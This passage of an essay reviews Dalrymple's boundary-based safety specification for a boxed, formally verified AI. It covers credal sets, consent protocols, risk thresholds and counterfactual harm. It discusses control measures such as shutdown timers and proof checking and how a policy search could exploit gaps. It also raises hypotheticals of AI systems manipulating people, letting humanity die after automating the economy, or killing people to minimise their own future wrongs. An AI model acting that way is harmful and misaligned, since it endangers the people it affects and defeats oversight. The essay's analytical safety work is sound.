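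Including everything would make the method useless. If s could be as high as 1, the worst case would be 0.81, and no braking strategy would pass. One commenter on the draft described the central hope as a set of models wide enough to include one that exposes any trick a dangerous AI system might try, but narrow enough that some useful policies still pass. The commenter thought much of the plan's difficulty lay in finding such a set, and that a much smaller example should exist if the idea worked. The commenter said Dalrymple agreed that this should be possible and planned to demonstrate it.

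The guarantee covers only distributions in the set. If the engineers' range for s ends at 0.03 and spilled oil raises s to 0.1, the real risk is 0.0081, about 11 times the proven limit. No range for s helps if the person walks towards the cart. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, acknowledges that credal sets help with known uncertainties but not with facts nobody has thought of.

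Dalrymple had once made a similar criticism of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose proposals for provably beneficial AI also rely on formal models. The objection was that a model of the world is not the world itself. By the time of the draft, Dalrymple thought it plausible that people could make good enough models, though probably only with credal sets.

Dalrymple also argued that if any of the plan's hypotheses were false, people would find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing when the checker can't find a proof, because the policy then stays contained, but less so when the credal set is too narrow or the list of prohibitions has a gap, because the proof may then succeed. Model checking can't detect a missing prohibition, so the plan relies on people and loophole-hunting tools to find the gap before the policy search exploits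 it.

### Cancer, pandemics and clean water

Boundary features would leave out many things people care about. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple expected the plan to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer. A bullet or a virus comes from outside the body, whereas cancer develops inside the Markov blanket, and an AI system would have to cross that boundary to treat it. Dalrymple accepted this because the hypothesis is only about existential safety, and humanity has always lived with cancer.

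The distinction depends on where a harm comes from, so the same disease can fall on either side of it. Tobacco smoke and radiation, for example, cause cancer by entering the body. An AI system that released a carcinogen could violate the specification even though the tumours grew inside people years later, provided that the trajectory and the measure of infiltration covered the exposure.

Other omissions threaten existential safety. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), another of Lakin's posts, asked whether destroying all of someone's food sources without touching their body would pierce their membrane. Dalrymple answered "almost surely not", so food needs a separate clause, as clean air and water do.

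These clauses are needed because boundary features alone don't satisfy the second claim of the hypothesis. An AI system that diverted the world's fresh water to cool its computers could kill almost everyone without first entering anyone's body.

Some of the extra clauses look easy to write. A clause on clean water would set limits on contaminants and a minimum supply per person, both of which engineers already measure. But in the comments on the draft, Dalrymple suggested a baseline in which everyone has the resources for at least their previous standard of living. This would protect people from more, but it would be far harder to formalise because living standards depend on prices, hospitals, transport and much else.

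### Testing the 80-decibel analogy

Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple uses a noise limit to illustrate how a simple rule can be sufficient. Even if you know little about music, you can be confident that your hearing is safe as long as the sound pressure level stays below 80 decibels. The rule works without distinguishing a symphony from a pneumatic drill. Similarly, a specification might protect people without describing a good life.

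The analogy supports the idea that safety can be simpler than value, but it also shows that a simple rule can miss cumulative harm. Noise damage depends on duration as well as loudness, so a limit on loudness alone doesn't limit the total dose. Sound at 80 decibels all week delivers 4.2 times as much energy (168/40) as the same sound during a 40-hour working week, which is equivalent to raising the level during working hours to about 86 decibels. The same issue would arise for a boundary specification, since a leak that is harmless for an hour might be harmful over a decade.

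The decibel limit also covers only one cause of deafness, since some antibiotics damage hearing too. This rarely matters for a concert organiser, who has no reason to look for other ways to deafen the audience. But an algorithm that searches through millions of policies may find one that harms people in a way the rule doesn't mention. A rule about boundaries could cover both sound and drugs, because both have to enter the body to damage hearing.

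The largest difference between a noise threshold and a boundary threshold is the evidence behind it. People can measure loudness with a cheap meter, researchers have compared the hearing of people exposed to different levels, and the 80-decibel threshold is based on a long history of observed injuries. Nobody has a meter for infiltration into a human being, or data on how many bits per second a person can safely tolerate, so a threshold for boundaries would initially be a guess.

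### Is any finite list enough?

A commenter on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* argued that no finite set of duties could ensure existential safety. In the commenter's example, an AI system automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, although the system never crossed anyone's boundary.

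One reply was that the AI system would be breaking a promise to support people, which would be a kind of theft and therefore a violation. But this works only if there was a promise, and it extends "boundary" to agreements, which Critch's definition doesn't cover. Dalrymple's own additions provide a better answer. A clause guaranteeing baseline resources would forbid the shutdown, as long as the trajectories were long enough to include it. If the policy ended before the shutdown, a proof about that policy would not reveal the danger.

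Another commenter, on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, argued that for any precise definition of a membrane, it should be easy either to find ways of destroying someone without piercing it or to show that preserving it would make ordinary life impossible. If someone's membrane included everything that affected them, preserving it would keep them safe, but other people would pierce it constantly. The commenter concluded that no reasonably precise definition could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. As someone replied, this is a prediction rather than a proof, but the examples so far favour the commenter, since closing each gap has required either a broader boundary or an extra clause.

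A third reader imagined an AI system that wanted to hurt a man called Steve. It could create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer, without telling him. People could add a rule against this, but a cleverer system would find something else, so patching every loophole that humans can find might be worthless. This is a good reason not to rely on boundaries to restrain an AI system that is already hostile. The hypothesis could still be true, because it needs only a list that keeps humanity safe, not one that protects Steve from every wrong.

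A prohibition on mass manipulation is particularly hard to write. In the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems*, someone asked how a specification could exclude AI-powered propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane. The checker would seem to need human values to tell a misleading argument from a good one, and the plan was supposed to avoid needing them.

Dalrymple answered first that the powerful AI system in the box would not be allowed to argue about what is good, only to prove that a proposed policy meets the specification. Second, the policy would lose points for pushing the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. If the credal set is very uncertain about human behaviour, a policy that broadcasts messages has a terrible worst case, because people might do almost anything in response. The best way to limit that worst case would be to leave people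 alone. Someone could still deliberately build a detailed model of how people respond to language, but Dalrymple treated this as a separate problem of misuse.

The questioner replied that almost everything a powerful AI system does will have some unpredictable effect on people, so the plan needs a measure of divergence that permits useful actions but excludes propaganda. This is a serious difficulty because building a reservoir also changes where people live and what they argue about, and a credal set that allows for any response to a message may also allow for any response to a reservoir.

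Some readers doubted that the list was needed. A commenter on *Safety First* pointed out that language models are trained on enormous amounts of text about what makes people happy, and that even GPT-4 could comment sensibly on a plan's side effects. The commenter argued that anyone with enough control over an AI system to stop it killing everyone could therefore also tell it to avoid anything its language model identified as a bad idea, but conceded that this probably wouldn't withstand strong optimisation by itself.

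Dalrymple defends formal rules by arguing that informal judgement is inconsistent, both between people and within one person, and that laws have done much to reduce bad behaviour. A system could use both formal rules and informal judgement by letting a language model veto policies that have passed the formal check. But laws work partly because courts interpret them and legislatures amend them, so the comparison also supports giving people regular opportunities to change the list.

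### Weeks or decades

The longer people rely on the list, the more complete it has to be. Kolly and Segerie describe Dalrymple as optimistic about finding features that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, because the AI system would be carrying out a project with enormous influence. Yet Dalrymple's draft says the founding coalition might set the main policy's time limit to "some number of decades", to allow for slow progress on alignment.

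The proposed safeguard is a shutdown timer. During training, the reward turns negative if the system fails to stop by a set time, so it should learn to finish and shut down. People can then inspect the results, revise the specification and train a new policy. Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for the main policy and a minute for the small systems that carry out its tasks. Dalrymple notes that this helps only if, under the specification, most people remain physically and mentally able to change course.

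Short periods also have to be very safe if people keep renewing them. Dalrymple suggests that a policy's score should stop rising once its probability of success reaches, say, 98%, because a system can always gain a little more certainty by acquiring more power. This cap is sensible for a task like delivering water. But if the other 2% were a chance of catastrophe, 34 weekly renewals would reduce the chance of avoiding one to about half. Even a risk of one in 10,000 per week adds up to about 14% over 30 years, assuming the weeks are independent.

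A list can also go out of date, because it cannot include harms that depend on inventions made after it was written. Boundaries are less vulnerable to this than a list of named weapons, since a new weapon still has to reach its victims, but the clauses on resources would need regular revision.

### The missing prototype

In 2023 Kolly and Segerie set out a roadmap that began with small demonstrations in the third quarter of that year, including a toy version of the video game *Super Mario* that used credal sets. A reader asked whether the world model would have to simulate human behaviour and politics. One of the two replied that the main need was a mathematical model of human boundaries, which a checker could use to verify that the AI system didn't hurt anyone with weapons, radiation or a lack of oxygen. The respondent would remain a bit sceptical until such a model, or a very convincing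 prototype, appeared.

A more critical commenter on the post recommended immediately building minimal prototypes of the hardest parts, and expected them to fail. The commenter proposed a robot factory as a test, arguing that if the plan couldn't produce a provably safe one, it was unlikely to produce anything useful enough to end the acute risk period. The commenter also rejected Dalrymple's estimate that the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

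After two years there was still no public *Super Mario* demonstration. In a later review of the post, one of its two writers called the lack of prototypes the main obstacle to recommending this kind of research to policymakers. Somebody should have built the toy version by then if it was easy, so its absence may mean that it is hard, which would be worth knowing.

Later work doesn't seem to have filled the gap. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) calls it an open question whether and how people can carry out the broader programme of guaranteed safe AI that Dalrymple and others proposed that year. The paper's method bounds the probability of harm, but someone still has to define harm, which it treats as a yes-or-no variable. Beck and Ramstead's method fits moving blankets to simulated flames and cells, not people, and doesn't verify a policy.

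Dalrymple marked the draft as largely outdated in March 2024, when the Safeguarded AI programme replaced it. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains the programme's later move towards general tools for mathematical assurance. The programme has since moved towards cybersecurity.

A useful prototype could be small. It would need a simulated person whose boundary is part of the model, a task that is easier to complete by crossing that boundary, and a checker that rejects policies that cross it but passes at least one that completes the task. It should also include a few harms that the designers of the features had not seen, because testing only known harms can't show whether the list of features is sufficient.

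## Consent, surgery and small exposures: which crossings are violations

A checker that rejected every policy in which something pierces a person's skin would also reject surgery. In his dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple (davidad) gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a cancerous tumour. An overprotective AI could stop the operation, and the patient would have no way to overrule it.

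A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* objected that a surgeon intrudes into a patient's boundary and is right to do so. Lakin replied that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, but added that consent doesn't always cancel a violation. A specification therefore needs a rule for when it does. Dalrymple wanted Critch's "boundary protocols" to provide one. Lakin wrote in *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* (2024) that Critch had explained the idea in conversation but had not yet written it up online.

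### Two paramecia

*«Boundaries», Part 3a*, by Critch, gives a short example of a crossing that isn't a violation. Alex and Bailey are paramecia, which are single-celled organisms. Alex's decision rule leads Alex to open up and exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex does this in a way that lets Bailey's own rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, then DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Similarly, the surgeon's patient hears what the operation involves, and her own decision rule leads her to sign the consent form.

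Infiltration is the same for a consensual exchange of DNA as for an assault. Suppose the DNA has 1,000 positions, each equally likely to hold any of four letters, and Bailey can't sense them in advance. Then 2,000 bits enter from the environment, whether Bailey accepts the exchange or Alex breaks in by force. Strictly, a decision rule describes Bailey perfectly only if infiltration is zero, which would rule out the exchange. "In accordance with the decision rule" must therefore mean something weaker, that the rule determines whether anything enters, even if what enters can't be predicted from it.

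A simple protocol based on this idea might have three steps:

1. Someone describes the proposed crossing to the person, who takes in the description through the senses.
2. The person's decision rule produces an action that counts as permission, such as a signature.
3. Until the person withdraws permission, infiltration that fits the description doesn't count as a violation.

The description matters because consent has limits. Critch later gave the example of an electrician, who may affect your home through the repairs you agreed to, but not by hacking your thermostat to send emails from your account, even though that is also electrical work. Dalrymple could not see how to express protocols mathematically, and even this simple version is hard to apply to some patients.

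### Deceived, unconscious and altered patients

Suppose a surgeon falsely tells a healthy woman that one of her kidneys is failing and, with her consent, removes it exactly as described. The protocol permits this theft because her decision rule worked normally throughout.

Viruses do something similar when they enter cells. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* pointed out that cells generally let viruses in, and couldn't see how to distinguish this from taking in nutrients without referring to the cell's preferences. Critch's requirement that the decision rule keep operating suggests an answer. A cell that absorbs sugar carries on as before, whereas an infected cell starts making viruses. But this doesn't resolve the woman's case, because she can live and make decisions with one kidney.

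Her decision rule offers another way to protect her, because it covers perceptions she never has. For example, it might give a 95% chance that she agrees after hearing the lie and a 1% chance after hearing the truth. The protocol could reject her consent unless she would probably have given it after an accurate description. However, any operation has many accurate descriptions. If a typical one would persuade her 30% of the time, an AI system that tried thousands of them on a model of her might find one that works 90% of the time.

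An unconscious patient's decision rule amounts to "lie still", which is compatible with any operation, including one by an organ thief. But a protocol that requires a positive act of permission forbids emergency surgery. Sobel's *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* has a similar case, in which Joe will be hit by a bus unless someone pushes him out of the way without asking. Pushing him to save him is permissible, but pushing him for amusement is not. A protocol could consult the decision rule that the person had before losing consciousness, which would probably permit the first push and forbid the second. This doesn't work for a newborn, who has no earlier rule.

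The philosopher Robert Nozick dealt with the same problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which describes a line around each person "in moral space" that others may cross with that person's consent. Sometimes nobody can get consent in advance, or only with great difficulty, as when the person has taken a vow of silence in a monastery for six months. Nozick would permit some of these crossings if the person responsible pays compensation afterwards. He concedes that saying the benefits must be "great enough" is little help unless society has some way of deciding when they are. Whoever writes a safety specification would have to decide this before an emergency.

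An AI system could also change a person's decision rule and then respect the changed rule. A commenter on Lakin's post about dissolution describes a membrane as a filter that an agent configures, and notes that a manipulated agent may configure it to let in harmful things. If the change involves a drug or an implant, Critch's framework can often detect it, either as infiltration or because the old rule no longer fits. The protocol would then have to check the history of a person's rule before accepting their consent.

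Slow persuasion is harder to detect because it can leave a person's decision rule unchanged. That rule includes how the person learns from what they perceive. After a year of carefully chosen messages, the same rule can produce a different answer to the same question because the person has different memories.

### Persuasion through the senses

Manipulation can leave infiltration at zero because messages arrive through the senses, which are the permitted inward channel. It can also produce consent. If an AI system's messages raise a man's chance of signing away his house from 1% to 90%, his signature still satisfies the protocol.

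In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Dalrymple gave a different definition of piercing a boundary. The definition uses two models of a person. The first is simplified so that the outside world affects the inside only through the senses. The second is the best model that has the same variables but allows influences to cross the boundary in any way. An act pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse, relative to the second's, than they would have been without the act.

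The simplified model describes people in normal operating conditions, so an extreme input can break it even through the usual channel. For example, a sound that damages someone's body changes their inside in ways that a model of hearing and thinking doesn't describe. Dalrymple applied the definition to a commenter's list of awkward cases:

| Act | Does it pierce the boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
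|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech uses the senses in the usual way |
| Not sharing a cure with a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help has no counterfactual impact |
| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
| Giving someone free food they would have bought | Probably not | They can still refuse it |
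| Offering a bad trade that someone will accept because of another person's advert | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency without corrupting it |
| Showing them the advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the advert works like typical human interaction |

Dalrymple noted of the concrete case that if someone is already effectively imprisoned, adding more concrete doesn't pierce their boundary, because the model's predictions get no worse. Oddly, people who have already lost their freedom would therefore have the least protection.

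Dalrymple called advertising a weak point of the whole concept, because the techniques advertisers already use are "pretty bad". An AI system could use any of them and stay within the range of typical interactions. If AI systems gradually made stronger manipulation common, that would become typical too, unless developers defined "typical" by the interactions common at a fixed date.

Dalrymple suggested two extra safeguards. The first is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people. Supervisory AI systems of roughly human ability would reject any proposed action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. The second is a formal criterion for deception, which would require modelling people's mental states as beliefs about the world. Dalrymple acknowledged that this model of the mind is not completely accurate.

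The ban looks more robust, but a system that can't send messages can't ask for consent. Human intermediaries would have to explain every proposed crossing and collect the answers. A commenter also thought a ban was politically unlikely, since countries and advertisers already use AI systems to influence people.

One defender of boundaries argued on LessWrong that propaganda is fundamentally different from stabbing because people can resist it, unless it comes from someone who could scan and simulate a brain. This is a fair point about most human persuaders, but the exception is close to what worries people about superhuman AI.

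### Carbon dioxide, alcohol and infection

In a comment on the dialogue by Lakin and davidad, Miyazono asked how much of a toxin you can give someone before it becomes a boundary violation. The examples were the carbon dioxide in your breath, a little alcohol, and a lot of alcohol.

A limit of zero would forbid ordinary life. In a city of a million people who each meet 20 others a day, there are 10 million encounters a day. If each has a one in a million chance of passing on a dangerous infection, we should expect ten infections a day. A zero-tolerance rule would have to forbid all 10 million encounters to prevent those ten infections.

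Consent doesn't solve this, because nobody can ask permission from everyone on a train. If we assume that passengers have agreed to normal exposure, the theory reduces to "implied consent" and the membrane adds nothing. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* raised this objection to very broad membranes.

The same difficulty arises in philosophical theories of rights. Sobel considers the view that every unwanted crossing of a person's boundary, however small, infringes their rights, and that all infringements are equally serious. On this view, it would be wrong to fly a plane with a one in a trillion chance of crashing into someone below, or even to throw a stick for a dog, since the stick might hit someone nobody had seen.

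An obvious solution is to permit any risk below some threshold. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, discusses a case that shows what can go wrong. Someone has to get rid of a toxic chemical and can dump it in a pond or a river. The pond exposes one neighbour to a one in a thousand risk of harm. The river exposes a million people downstream to a risk of one in a million each. If the threshold lies between these two figures, the rule forbids the pond and permits the river. But if the risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is

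1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63,

which is about 630 times the risk from the pond.

Small exposures from many sources also add up for one person. A resting adult breathes out roughly 18 litres of carbon dioxide an hour, which raises the concentration in a sealed 30-cubic-metre room by about 600 parts per million an hour. If a rule lets each person add up to 1,000 parts per million an hour, eight people can all obey it and together raise the concentration by about 4,800 parts per million an hour.

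A commenter on Lakin's post worried that one AI system might release a harmless amount of toxic gas, while a billion such systems together would make the planet uninhabitable. If each of a billion systems imposes an independent one-in-a-billion annual risk of death on the same person, that person's total annual risk is again about 63%. Keeping the total to one in a million would mean limiting each system to about one in 10¹⁵. A specification therefore needs a limit on the total risk, and somebody has to divide that limit among the systems.

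Nozick recognised this problem of accumulation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Banning every small risk would be unnecessarily strict, but choosing which ones to permit seems to require a central authority. He also doubted that a theory of natural rights could supply a threshold. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, there is no minimum for certain harm, and it is hard to see why there should be one for probable harm.

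Sobel thinks the most promising solution is to give crossings different weights. Borrowing someone's tennis racket without permission to save a life is acceptable, but taking their kidney isn't. A specification could then treat a spoonful of sherry in someone's soup differently from a bottle of gin. Lakin's distinction between violation and dissolution is a simple version of the same idea. Injecting someone with harmless saline violates their boundary, but injecting them with poison dissolves it, and preventing dissolution matters more. A commenter replied that forcing saline on someone several times a day might eventually amount to dissolution too. The weights would therefore have to account for repetition.

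Weighting crossings by seriousness creates a problem for the boundary approach. Sobel considers measuring seriousness either by an objective scale or by how much the person minds. He argues that using an objective scale means giving up the idea that people have authority over what belongs to them, while measuring by how much they mind gives them little protection against crossings they don't much mind. In an AI specification, the second measure would bring back the preferences that Critch hoped to avoid by starting with boundaries.

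Smith proposes considering how normal a harmful outcome would be, as well as how probable. Suppose someone picks one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers at random, only one of which contains a bullet, and fires it at a sleeping person. The risk of death is one in 600,000, which a threshold of one in 500,000 would permit. Making toast also carries a tiny risk of killing a neighbour in a fire. Smith argues that only the shooting infringes anyone's rights. A fatal toaster fire would need a special explanation, such as faulty wiring and a neighbour who slept through the alarm, whereas the gun going off would not, because one of the chambers had to contain the bullet.

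This test matches most people's judgement about revolvers and toast, but it's less helpful for infections. Flu spreading on a crowded train needs no special explanation, so a strict version of the test might forbid commuting in winter. An AI system would also need a ranking of outcomes by normality, which a probabilistic world model doesn't provide.

A third approach, which Nozick attributes to the legal philosopher Charles Fried, is for people to agree to impose ordinary risks on one another. Everyone accepts some danger from other people's driving, for example, in exchange for being allowed to drive. Nozick objects that children who die from these risks never get the benefit. The exchange is also less convincing for AI systems, because they don't run the risks they impose. The people exposed may still benefit from them, though.

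### Property, towns, birth and euthanasia

Some boundaries depend on convention. *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* quotes Critch's early statement that a boundary is not "an entirely subjective judgement" of the living system it surrounds, but his examples include the fence around a family's yard. Secretly moving the fence a metre doesn't move the property line, and measuring the flow of information across the yard won't show who owns it.

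Property rights would fill some gaps that bodily boundaries leave. In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin suggested that destroying someone's food could be a violation if membranes extended to property. Someone replied that most people's food sources belong to a farmer. Burning a crop would therefore violate the farmer's boundary but not those of the people who go hungry, and an AI system that bought the entire harvest at a fair price would violate no one's boundary.

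Town boundaries are at least as conventional. A line drawn on a map determines whether a new pipeline needs permission from one council or two.

Miyazono also asked when a foetus or baby gets its own boundary. For a consent protocol, the answer determines whether the mother's permission for an operation is enough or whether someone must consider the child separately. Parents usually give permission for young children, and the age at which children can decide for themselves varies from place to place.

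Euthanasia is hard to classify even when the patient's wishes are clear. The request comes from the patient's own decision rule, so the crossing seems permitted. But Critch said that a crossing respects Bailey's boundary if Bailey's rule can continue operating, and euthanasia ends the patient's rule for good. Philosophers are divided too. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* reports John Locke's view that you can't give someone permission to kill you, because you have no right to kill yourself. Nozick disagreed, except where you have an obligation to somebody else.

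Miyazono suggested adopting the boundaries that the law already protects. Developers then wouldn't have to change the law first or choose which parts of it have an objective basis. The practical argument for this is strong, because courts and legislatures have worked on such questions for centuries and have answered many of those above, including who may consent for a child, when doctors may treat an unconscious patient and how much a factory may emit.

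Using the law to decide which crossings are violations gives up a large part of the claim to objectivity. Two observers might agree that a doctor's injection crossed a patient's skin and stopped her heart, yet the injection would be a violation under one country's law and not under another's. Laws can also be unjust. If a government withdrew legal protection from a minority, an AI system that followed the law would stop protecting them. Developers could prevent this by fixing the legal boundaries at a particular date, but the system would then ignore later improvements in the law.

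Lakin came to doubt that piercing a boundary has to be objective. If someone's talking distracts you, Lakin would usually advise you to become less distractible, because if people could declare their own boundaries, they could make unlimited demands on everyone else. Blowing an airhorn in someone's ear is different because society has decided to blame the person who does it.

Miyazono guessed that boundaries which emerge without convention might be enough to preserve life, apart from corner cases such as euthanasia. A specification could use these boundaries for killing and serious injury and rely on the law for property and towns. People would still have to choose the limits on exposure, so measurement could show that something had crossed a boundary, but often not whether the crossing was a violation.

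### Separation and closeness

A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* objected to treating boundaries as the normal state. Critch had written that living systems sometimes do "funky things" like opening up to each other. The commenter compared this to saying that people sometimes do funky things like getting out of their cars. In the commenter's view, boundaries are so good for coordination that people might overuse them and end up lonely, just as they might forget to get out of their cars because cars are so good for getting around. The commenter would start from a situation and a goal, then ask which boundaries would help. Two people locked in a tiny closet, for instance, have to cooperate without any personal space.

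One reply was that personal space in a closet isn't a boundary in Critch's sense, because people don't "set" or "establish" his kind of boundary. This resolves the closet example, since both people still have their own skin and minds, but not the complaint about loneliness.

Critch's later work is more sympathetic to closeness. He described people absorbing each other's preferences as a feature of human cooperation, and compared it to the way an embryo's cells open channels to one another as they build a body. He also wrote that there is a kind of comfort in crossing a boundary slightly and finding that it's all right. Another participant in the discussion of Lakin's post suggested that a friendship has its own membrane. If so, an AI system that kept two friends apart could violate a boundary without touching either of them, but somebody would have to decide which relationships have such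 a boundary.

Even with a good consent protocol, a specification can favour separation, because an AI system will sometimes misread consent. Without such errors, a welcome hug and no hug would both count as zero violations. Suppose a care robot misreads consent once in a thousand times, and the specification allows at most a one in ten thousand chance of a violation per day. The robot can't help anyone out of bed even once a day without exceeding that limit, while a robot that never touches anybody meets it. The simplest way to satisfy the specification is therefore to leave people alone, unless it also requires the robot to provide care.

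## Refraining from violations or preventing them

A rule of "no boundary violations" could forbid a robot to commit violations itself, or it could require the robot to minimize violations by everyone, including itself. A care robot that never touches anyone would follow the first version, even if it did nothing while an intruder attacked the person in its care. It could break the second by failing to intervene.

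Suppose five men are driving to a village to assault five people, one each. An AI system that controls a truck can stop them only by ramming a car coming the other way. This would block the road and injure the car's driver, a woman who has nothing to do with the attack. If the collision is exactly as serious as one assault, the system's choice depends on the rule it follows:

| What the rule looks at | Ram the car | Hold back | Choice |
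|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own violations | 1 | 0 | Hold back |
| Everyone's violations | 1 | 5 | Ram |
| The score of the worst-off citizen | −1 | −1 | Either |

The worst-off-citizen rule, Dalrymple's formula from August 2022, depends on how serious the worst violation is, not on how many violations there are. The system would ram the woman's car to prevent even a single assault if her injury were slightly milder than an assault, but if her injury were slightly worse, it would not ram the car even if the men were about to assault a thousand people.

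In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick calls someone who wants to minimise total violations a "utilitarian of rights". He instead treats rights as side constraints, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of its goals and are not themselves a goal. Even if violations matter a great deal, he argues, we shouldn't simply aim for as few as possible, because people are separate. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now for their own benefit later, but the woman's injury benefits the five villagers, not her or some larger being that includes them all.

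This is a good reason to hold back when five assaults are at stake, but a safety specification also has to settle whether side constraints still apply in a catastrophe, a question Nozick says he hopes largely to avoid. If the five men were carrying a virus that would kill a million people, most readers would probably want the truck to move. Developers could write in an exception above some number of deaths. But by Nozick's own comparison, a borrowed tool is still a tool if you may use it in a forbidden way whenever the gain is large enough, so a specification with that exception would still treat people as tools.

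Side constraints also need rules for defence. Nozick would allow force against an aggressor, but he is unsure about an innocent person thrown down a well at you, or innocent people strapped to the front of an attacker's tank. He writes that any view based on non-aggression must eventually settle such cases explicitly. For an AI system, they would have to be settled before deployment.

### Is a system that obeys constraints safe?

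*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) argues that AI systems can follow standard versions of deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions, without being especially safe. One reason is that a rule about an agent's own acts also covers its future acts. "Ensure that you do not kill innocent people" could forbid each act of killing an innocent person, or it could require the agent to kill as few innocent people as possible over its lifetime.

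Suppose the truck's controller predicts that a fault will make it injure five pedestrians tomorrow, and that ramming the woman's car is the only way to get itself switched off today. It must hold back if the rule applies to each act, but it should ram her if the rule is to minimize its lifetime total of violations. Designers who write a specification that counts only the system's own violations therefore still have to state which rule they mean.

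D'Alessandro's most extreme example starts from the principle, accepted by many deontologists, that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Creating a person causes both pains and pleasures, so the principle makes it wrong to create anyone unless the pleasures are vastly greater. An AI system that accepted this argument might expect that people would use it to settle other galaxies, and that it would thereby help create 10²³ people or more. If it wanted to minimise its own lifetime wrongs, it would readily choose to kill the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today. A system that refused to commit any wrong, even to avoid committing more later, might instead try to persuade humanity to stop having children.

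A ban on the system's own boundary violations does better here, because creating a person doesn't cross the boundary of anyone who already exists. A rule that minimises violations by anyone does much worse. If each of those 10²³ people would suffer just one theft or assault in their lifetime, forcibly sterilising everyone alive today would prevent about ten trillion violations for each one it involved.

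Libertarian deontology, which is based on self-ownership, is the moral theory closest to the boundary approach. D'Alessandro thinks it may avoid some of these problems. But it has trouble with someone who buys up all of a scarce vital resource, or a hobbyist who engineers a deadly virus in a garage. An AI system that only restrained itself would not stop the hobbyist, which is the main argument for giving some system the job of preventing violations.

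Risk thresholds keep a prohibition from ruling out all activity, but D'Alessandro points out that they don't rank the acts they forbid. A system that had to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction would need such a ranking. Severity scores can help, but the worst-off-citizen score wouldn't, because the worst-off citizen is equally badly off after one death or eight billion.

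### Harm compared with what?

A system that answers only for its own effects needs a way to calculate them, which means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, offer a definition of harm based on causal models. They also prove that learning algorithms which can't reason about alternatives are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after some changes in their environment. In simplified form, the harm that an action a does to someone, given the outcome y, is

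harm(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

Here y* is an outcome that some default action might have produced, P(y* | a, y) is the probability that it would have produced y*, given what actually happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The sum is over all possible y*.

The result depends heavily on the default. In one of Lakin's examples, a man has a heart attack and someone nearby fails to save him. We expect a doctor to know how to save him, but not a mule farmer. Let U be 1 if the man lives and 0 if he dies, and suppose that treatment would have saved him with probability 0.6. A doctor whose default is to treat him causes a harm of 0.6 by doing nothing, while a farmer whose default is to do nothing causes no harm by doing nothing. The definition also implies that an agent that takes its default action never causes harm. The choice of default therefore matters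 a great deal, but Richens and colleagues don't provide a general method for making it.

Lakin suggested that boundaries could determine what duties people have to others. In this view, only you can control your actions, so by default other people should mind their own business. Any further duties come from a few agreements. A doctor, for example, has agreed to treat patients, but a farmer hasn't. Where the law requires passers-by to help, Lakin treats living there as agreeing to do so.

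This gives sensible answers for the doctor and the farmer, but it doesn't generally pick out one default action. An AI system that has run a town's water pumps for ten years without a contract could keep pumping or stop, and neither would cross anyone's boundary. The formula requires a single default, but "mind your own business" permits both. Lakin's agreements could settle the matter only if someone had made one. They also don't cover a baby, who needs care from the start but hasn't made any agreements.

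There is also a circularity, because Dalrymple's definition of piercing a boundary needs a default before it can identify a violation. The definition, given in the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, compares how well a model of a person predicts them with how well it would have predicted them without the act in question. Critch's infiltration avoids this comparison, but it measures what gets in and doesn't identify which agent is responsible.

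ARIA's later programme uses doing nothing as the default, which is the obvious choice but can penalise harmless projects. Suppose that 10,000 residents of a city of a million, chosen at random, are assaulted each year. A new reservoir changes who lives where and who meets whom, so a different 10,000 people become victims. About 9,900 of them would otherwise have escaped, and the formula counts them as harmed by the reservoir. It does not subtract the 9,900 people who escaped because of the reservoir. A system that had to keep this figure near zero could build almost nothing.

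Philosophers call a similar problem the paralysis argument. Ordinary actions change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so anyone who must avoid causing harm seems obliged to do as little as possible. D'Alessandro favours the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it if the behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk in advance. Each resident's risk is 1% with or without the reservoir, so the reservoir is acceptable on this view. A specification could apply this reply by comparing each person's risk before the event instead of the outcomes afterwards.

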